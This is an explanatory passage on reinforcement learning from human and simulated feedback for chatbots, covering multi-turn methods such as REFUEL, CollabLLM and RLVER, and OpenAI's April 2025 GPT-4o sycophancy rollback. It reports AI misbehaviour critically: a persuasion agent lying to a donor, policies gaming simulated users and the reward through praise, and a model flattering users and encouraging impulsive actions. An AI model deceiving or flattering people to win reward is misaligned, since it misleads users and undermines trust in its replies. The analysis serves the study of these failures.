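The difficult part is deciding which new criteria to keep. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* keeps a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the correct final answer. This test wouldn't work for a funeral speech, which has no correct answer. Rezaei and colleagues rely on o3-mini to judge which differences matter, and Shao and colleagues' selection rule checks whether a criterion distinguishes between reports, but not whether people care about it. For dialogue, a small sample of human judgements could show whether people prefer responses that meet a new criterion.

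### Keeping the responses varied

A policy's responses can become repetitive even when its reward is accurate. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, both policies eventually underwent mode collapse, repeatedly producing nearly the same response. The expert scored each response separately, so a good story earned the same reward no matter how many similar stories the policy had already written. The researchers had to choose by hand when to stop training.

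Fresh judgements also become less informative as the policy's replies become less varied. Suppose half of its condolence replies open with "I'm so sorry for your loss". If people compare 1,500 random pairs, about 750 will contain one reply with the phrase and one without, which is plenty to learn whether they like it. If 99% of replies open that way, only about 30 pairs will. The reward model therefore gets little evidence to correct its preference for the phrase when that preference has distorted the replies most.

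Anthropic faced this problem in its weekly updates because reinforcement learning had narrowed the policy's range of responses. It showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different points in training and different weeks. This adds variety to the reward model's data with little extra effort, but it doesn't make any single policy's responses more varied. A stronger KL penalty can, but it slows improvement. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty in their story experiments.

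Written critiques can help the policy find different responses. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Huang, Cheng and colleagues give the policy a set of its failed responses and the judge's critiques, then ask it for improved versions. If nearly all the original responses failed, one successful revision replaces a failure in the GRPO group. The policy's responses stayed more varied during training, and it solved more mathematics problems when it had several attempts.

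On chat and creative writing, this raised a Llama model's average score to 50.2, against 40.9 for the best alternative, though a Qwen model gained only two points. Huang and colleagues report reaching the same quality in less than half the training steps, but each step also generates a second set of responses, so computation falls by much less. The method can widen the search for good responses, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate because it leaves the judge unchanged.

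### Does semi-online training suit slow human feedback?

Semi-online training reduces waiting but not the number of judgements. Suppose people label the responses directly for semi-online DPO, with 64 responses per update and ten minutes per response. At s = 10, the five readers would receive 640 responses at a time, and each would spend about 21 hours judging their share. A run of 2,000 updates would still need 128,000 judgements, and one batch of 1,500 would cover only about 23 updates. At much longer intervals, the policy would be learning from increasingly old responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 10 nearly as good as fully online training for chat, but s = 100 unstable.

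It makes more sense to update the policy's responses and the reward on separate schedules. A cheap judge model can score new responses every step or every ten steps, while people provide a large batch of judgements every few hundred. Ye and Benton's fine-tuning experiments worked with 250 to 800 steps between updates to the judge. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) formalizes this slower schedule, with large batches of preferences arriving between infrequent policy updates.

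How often the judge needs updating depends on how quickly the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. In the research-plan task, where over-optimisation was more sudden, Ye and Benton updated the judge every 250 steps, which they could do quickly because an AI model wrote the critiques. Human experts might need a week for each batch, during which the developer would have to either pause training or continue with the old judge. Pausing frees expensive machines for other jobs, while continuing risks damage that the next update might not reverse.

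## What changes when conversations have many turns and the judges are real users?

In a conversation, a reply's value depends partly on what the user says next, so a trainer can't fully judge a reply in isolation. The next message can come from a stored conversation, a language model that plays the user, or a real person. Simulated users have made online training practical for long conversations, but they are usually more cooperative than people, and a model that improves with them may not improve with real users. Real users know what they wanted, but they tend to approve of replies that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT, trained partly on users' votes, because it was too flattering.

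### Why scoring one reply at a time falls short

Suppose the model can either draft the grieving user's speech or ask a question about their father. An AI judge scores the draft 0.7 and the question 0.4. If the model gives the draft, the user would have to rewrite most of it, and the conversation would end with a speech worth 0.6. If it asks the question, the user's answer would lead to a speech worth 0.9. Training on the judge's scores makes the model less likely to ask the question, even though asking leads to the better speech.

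*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. A Llama model wrote the code immediately and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as removing punctuation and common words. The researchers' own model first asked which method to use and how to handle errors, then wrote code that passed every test. A helpfulness judge preferred the immediate code, and only a reward that accounted for later turns clearly favoured asking first.

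Scoring only the finished conversation creates a different difficulty, known as credit assignment. If five replies share one score, a clumsy second reply gets the same credit as the good ones around it. The trainer needs a separate value for each reply:

Q(s, y) = E( r(finished conversation) ), given reply y at point s

This is the Q-value from Q-learning, applied to a whole reply instead of a token. The average covers everything the user and the policy might write afterwards.

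A log can't provide this value for a reply that nobody sent. If the chatbot wrote a draft, the log contains the user's reaction to the draft, but not the answer they would have given if the chatbot had asked about their father. A reward model can score an untried reply to a stored prompt, but somebody or something has to write the user's next message to show where that reply leads.

### Rewriting old conversations with hindsight

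One solution is to keep training offline and generate the missing parts of the log. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this with about 1,000 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and a similar number in which one person gave another emotional support.

Their method relies on it being easier to see what somebody should have said after reading the other person's reaction. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks three weak replies and suggests better ones. The researchers choose one suggestion at random, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 writes the rest of the conversation from that point. They fine-tuned this copy on human conversations because ordinary language models made the other person too agreeable. A version trained on the least successful quarter of conversations simulates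 more difficult people. A language model then scores each new conversation, and the researchers use ILQL, the offline method from Snell and colleagues, to train a policy on both the old and new conversations.

In the donation task, the results were much clearer with simulated people than with real ones. Simulated donors gave the trained agent an average of 85 cents out of a possible $2, compared with 64 cents for an agent trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 generated from scratch. In a study with 15 real people, the averages were 57 and 52 cents. Donations to the trained agent had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so the five-cent difference is weak evidence that it raises more money. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent's main strength is handling sceptical people, who were more common in the simulation. In the emotional support study, also with 15 people, users rated the agent's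 helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the next best agent.

In one sample conversation, the agent tried to win over a reluctant donor by saying, "I have children of my own." It may have learned such claims from the human conversations, but because the reward was the size of the donation, a lie that raised more money would count as a good reply.

### REFUEL

Training only on the last reply of a stored conversation, with the earlier turns as the prompt, causes another problem. A different model wrote the earlier replies, so the policy doesn't learn to continue conversations it has shaped itself. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this covariate shift. Their method, REFUEL, trains the policy on its own conversations with a simulated user.

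The policy and the simulated user talk for up to five turns. The trainer then picks a turn at random, has the policy write a different reply there, and continues the conversation from that reply to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations. Because they are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference between their scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other. Later turns vary by chance, so each estimate is noisy, but the estimates are correct on average.

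The policy learns by minimising

L = ( (1/η) · [ Δ(y) − Δ(y′) ] − [ r − r′ ] )²

y and y′ are the two replies, and r and r′ are the scores of the conversations they led to. Δ is the log-ratio from DPO, measured against the policy at the start of the round, and η controls the size of the change. As in DPO, subtracting cancels the term that nobody can compute, so REFUEL doesn't need a value function. In the funeral example, the conversations scored 0.9 and 0.6. With η = 1, the loss is zero when the odds of asking the question instead of writing the draft have risen by a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35.

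Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for two rounds, generating new conversations in each round. They also tested REBEL, a method with the same squared loss, on different mixtures of stored and fresh text. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's conversations to the starting model's.

| Conversation before the reply | Replies trained | First turn | Fifth turn | Average of five turns |
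|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last only, stored replies | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Stored | Last only, fresh replies | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored | Any turn, scored by the finished conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Policy's own | Last only, fresh replies | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Policy's own | Any turn, scored by the finished conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Fresh replies raised the average by almost five points. Using the policy's own conversations added two or three more, as did scoring replies by how the conversation went afterward. The test used only 500 prompts, so gaps of that size in a single column could be due to chance. But by the fifth turn, REFUEL was 16 points ahead of fully offline training, a gap far too large to be chance. In conversations, then, it matters whether both the reply and the text before it are fresh.

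A 70-billion-parameter Llama model still had a higher average, 61.2%, although REFUEL did better from the fourth turn on. The Llama model also played the user in both training and testing, so these results show only that the policy learned to talk to that simulated user.

### CollabLLM and RLVER

To score a reply, CollabLLM simulates the next few turns several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score combines task success with an AI judge's rating of interactivity, minus a penalty for length. Simulating more turns generally helped, and Wu and colleagues recommend two as a compromise between quality and computation.

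They used this reward for both offline and online DPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | Similarity to target document | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy | Interactivity when editing documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Starting model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
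| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

For this reward, offline training could produce most of the improvement. The online stage added a point or less on the three measures of task success and ten points on interactivity, which an AI judge also scored during training. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the online stage followed the offline one.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the starting model. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real users. But the model also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it asked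 for information they had already given.

*RLVER*, from Tencent (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), bases the reward on a simulated user's feelings. A language model plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model playing the user reasons about how that person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

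This reward is a language model's judgement, although Wang and colleagues call it verifiable because the score follows from explicit reasoning about the user's situation. No fixed check can determine whether a person would feel better.

Online PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. Its maths score fell by only about one point. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The gain was smaller on everyday conversation, from 37.8 to 62.1.

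Training with a more demanding simulated user produced a worse policy. This user accepted fewer of the model's approaches and revealed less about its feelings. The policy trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test. Even when tested with the demanding user, this policy scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the policy trained with the easier user. This is probably because the demanding user rarely rewarded anything the untrained policy tried, so the policy had little to learn from.

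During training, the policy praised users more often. Wang and colleagues interpret this new behaviour as genuine empathy and argue that it isn't reward hacking, because the replies did not simply get longer. But longer replies are only one way to exploit the score. A simulated user who likes praise would also reward flattery, and nobody asked real people whether the trained model's replies helped them.

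### How closely simulated users match people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether gains with a simulated user carry over to people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. In some cases this was a larger Qwen model told to play a person, and in another it was the same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

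The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. In WildBench, AI judges use checklists to assess replies to real requests. In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a person | 55.4% | 50.6% |
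| Same, with a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Same, with a personality as well | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model, but brought no detectable improvement in conversations with people. With the fine-tuned simulated user, the same assistant scored 72.9, almost ten points below the assistant trained with that user. This is similar to reward hacking, except that the policy adapts to the simulated user's habits as well as the judge's.

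Simulating the user with a larger model helped when the model was fine-tuned, but not when it was only role-playing. The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing, and made no significant difference for maths or code. Tasks without a checkable answer therefore need a realistic simulated user most.

CollabLLM seems to contradict this, because it used a role-playing model and did help people. It started from a larger assistant, and its reward included task success and a length penalty. Either difference might have limited how much the policy could gain by pleasing its partner, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

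In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer service agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. Simulated users also gave more information at once and complained less. The agent solved 63.6% of problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

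Four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, which appears to conflict with the success of the fine-tuned simulated user in the other study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. Their tasks require the user to stick to a detailed set of facts, while open conversation is closer to the messages in WildChat. Simulated users may need to be realistic in different ways for different tasks.

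In the customer service study, the results of an automatic check also differed from users' judgments. A program marked each conversation by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even when part of a conversation can be verified, the check may not measure what the user cares about.

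A simulated user, like a reward model, can become less accurate as the policy changes. If the policy starts opening every reply with a question, old conversations may contain no evidence of how quickly people would lose patience. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated user periodically, much as developers can update a judge with new expert feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

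Collecting reactions from real users avoids the problem of simulating them, but those reactions are still only a proxy for whether a reply helped. OpenAI learned this with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* described the withdrawn model as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed the behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

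OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It said that votes can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish separate tests of each change, so we can't tell how much the votes contributed.

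An example shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. Training favors the flattering reply once votes exceed about 43% of the total, even though neither set of scores has changed.

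The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the user trial relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The votes were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattering people would do well in the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

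### Learning from what users write next

Users' next messages often reveal much more about what was good in a reply than a thumbs-up does. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, but 26.5% returned to an earlier request with a correction, clarification or other feedback. After the fifth turn, the share returning to an earlier request was 83%.

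Meta used these conversations in two ways. In the first, a Llama model uses the user's feedback to rewrite the reply that prompted it. DPO then trains the policy on the pair, with the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. For example, if a user asked for a shorter speech with no jokes, the policy would learn to prefer the revised speech given only the conversation before the first speech.

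The second method covers requests without feedback. A language model writes a short description of each user's preferences based on their past conversations. The policy writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using that description. Online DPO then trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative replies and 36% concise ones.

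The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the feedback in that experiment came from simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions. The second method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval. Jin and colleagues also report that people's ratings supported the gains in personalisation.

These experiments used stored conversations rather than a live service. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Meta replaced the replies users had seen with new ones from Llama, so a complaint that a speech was too long might follow a short speech. The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original. This removed some of these mismatches, but it also allowed the reward model's score to override the user's feedback.

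### Satisfied users and well-served users

Suppose the grieving user shares a draft of the speech with a story that will hurt their mother. One reply calls the speech beautiful, and another praises most of it but warns about the story. The user may well give the first reply a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. They might reverse both votes after the funeral, but the chatbot will already have been rewarded based on the original votes.

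Users can also approve of a reply because they can't see what is wrong with it. Someone who asks about a symptom usually can't check the medical advice, and the reluctant donor couldn't know whether the person asking for the donation had children. Only some users vote, and they may differ from those who don't. Whether users return is also an unreliable sign of quality, since they may return because the chatbot helped them or because they have come to depend on it.

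There are still strong reasons to use these signals. Only the user knows whether they wanted a draft or a chance to talk, and users make requests that developers would not think to test. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Some reactions may be better signals than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used heart reactions because their meaning was clear, they were common enough, and they correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users came back.

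Users' feedback is most reliable on things they can observe and that are mainly theirs to decide, such as tone, length, and whether the reply addressed their request. It is least reliable on facts they can't check and advice whose results come later. A specific correction is therefore safer to learn from than general approval, and developers need another way to reward accuracy and attention to the user's longer-term interests. They could also ask some users again once the results are known, though they would get far fewer answers.

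### What a delay between collection and training buys

A chatbot could in principle update itself after every conversation. If developers instead collect feedback first and train later, as in Jaques and colleagues' offline training, they can inspect the data and test the model before release. They also have time to look for groups of people voting together to change the model's behaviour, and they can keep an older version to restore.

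The GPT-4o episode shows the limits of this protection. OpenAI had time to test the update, but its tests did not measure the fault, and it recognised the problem only after release. It could recover because it had an earlier version available. A system that updated continuously would need regular saved copies to do the same, and if its behaviour worsened gradually, developers might not know which copy to restore.

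The drawback is that the feedback is about an older policy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If votes on one version are used to train the next, the policy learns from reactions to replies it may no longer write. A new bad habit can also reach every user before any feedback about it is used in training.

However, old feedback can stay useful for a long time. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated user on messages that people sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. When they tested their assistants with a second simulated user, trained on messages from a different period to different models, the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned user scored 82.8 out of 100, compared with 76.8 for the best one trained with a role-playing model. What people ask for and how they phrase it may change slowly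 enough for developers to learn from old logs. But developers need new conversations to learn how people react to a habit the policy has just acquired, and they can collect these by releasing the new version to a small group of users first.
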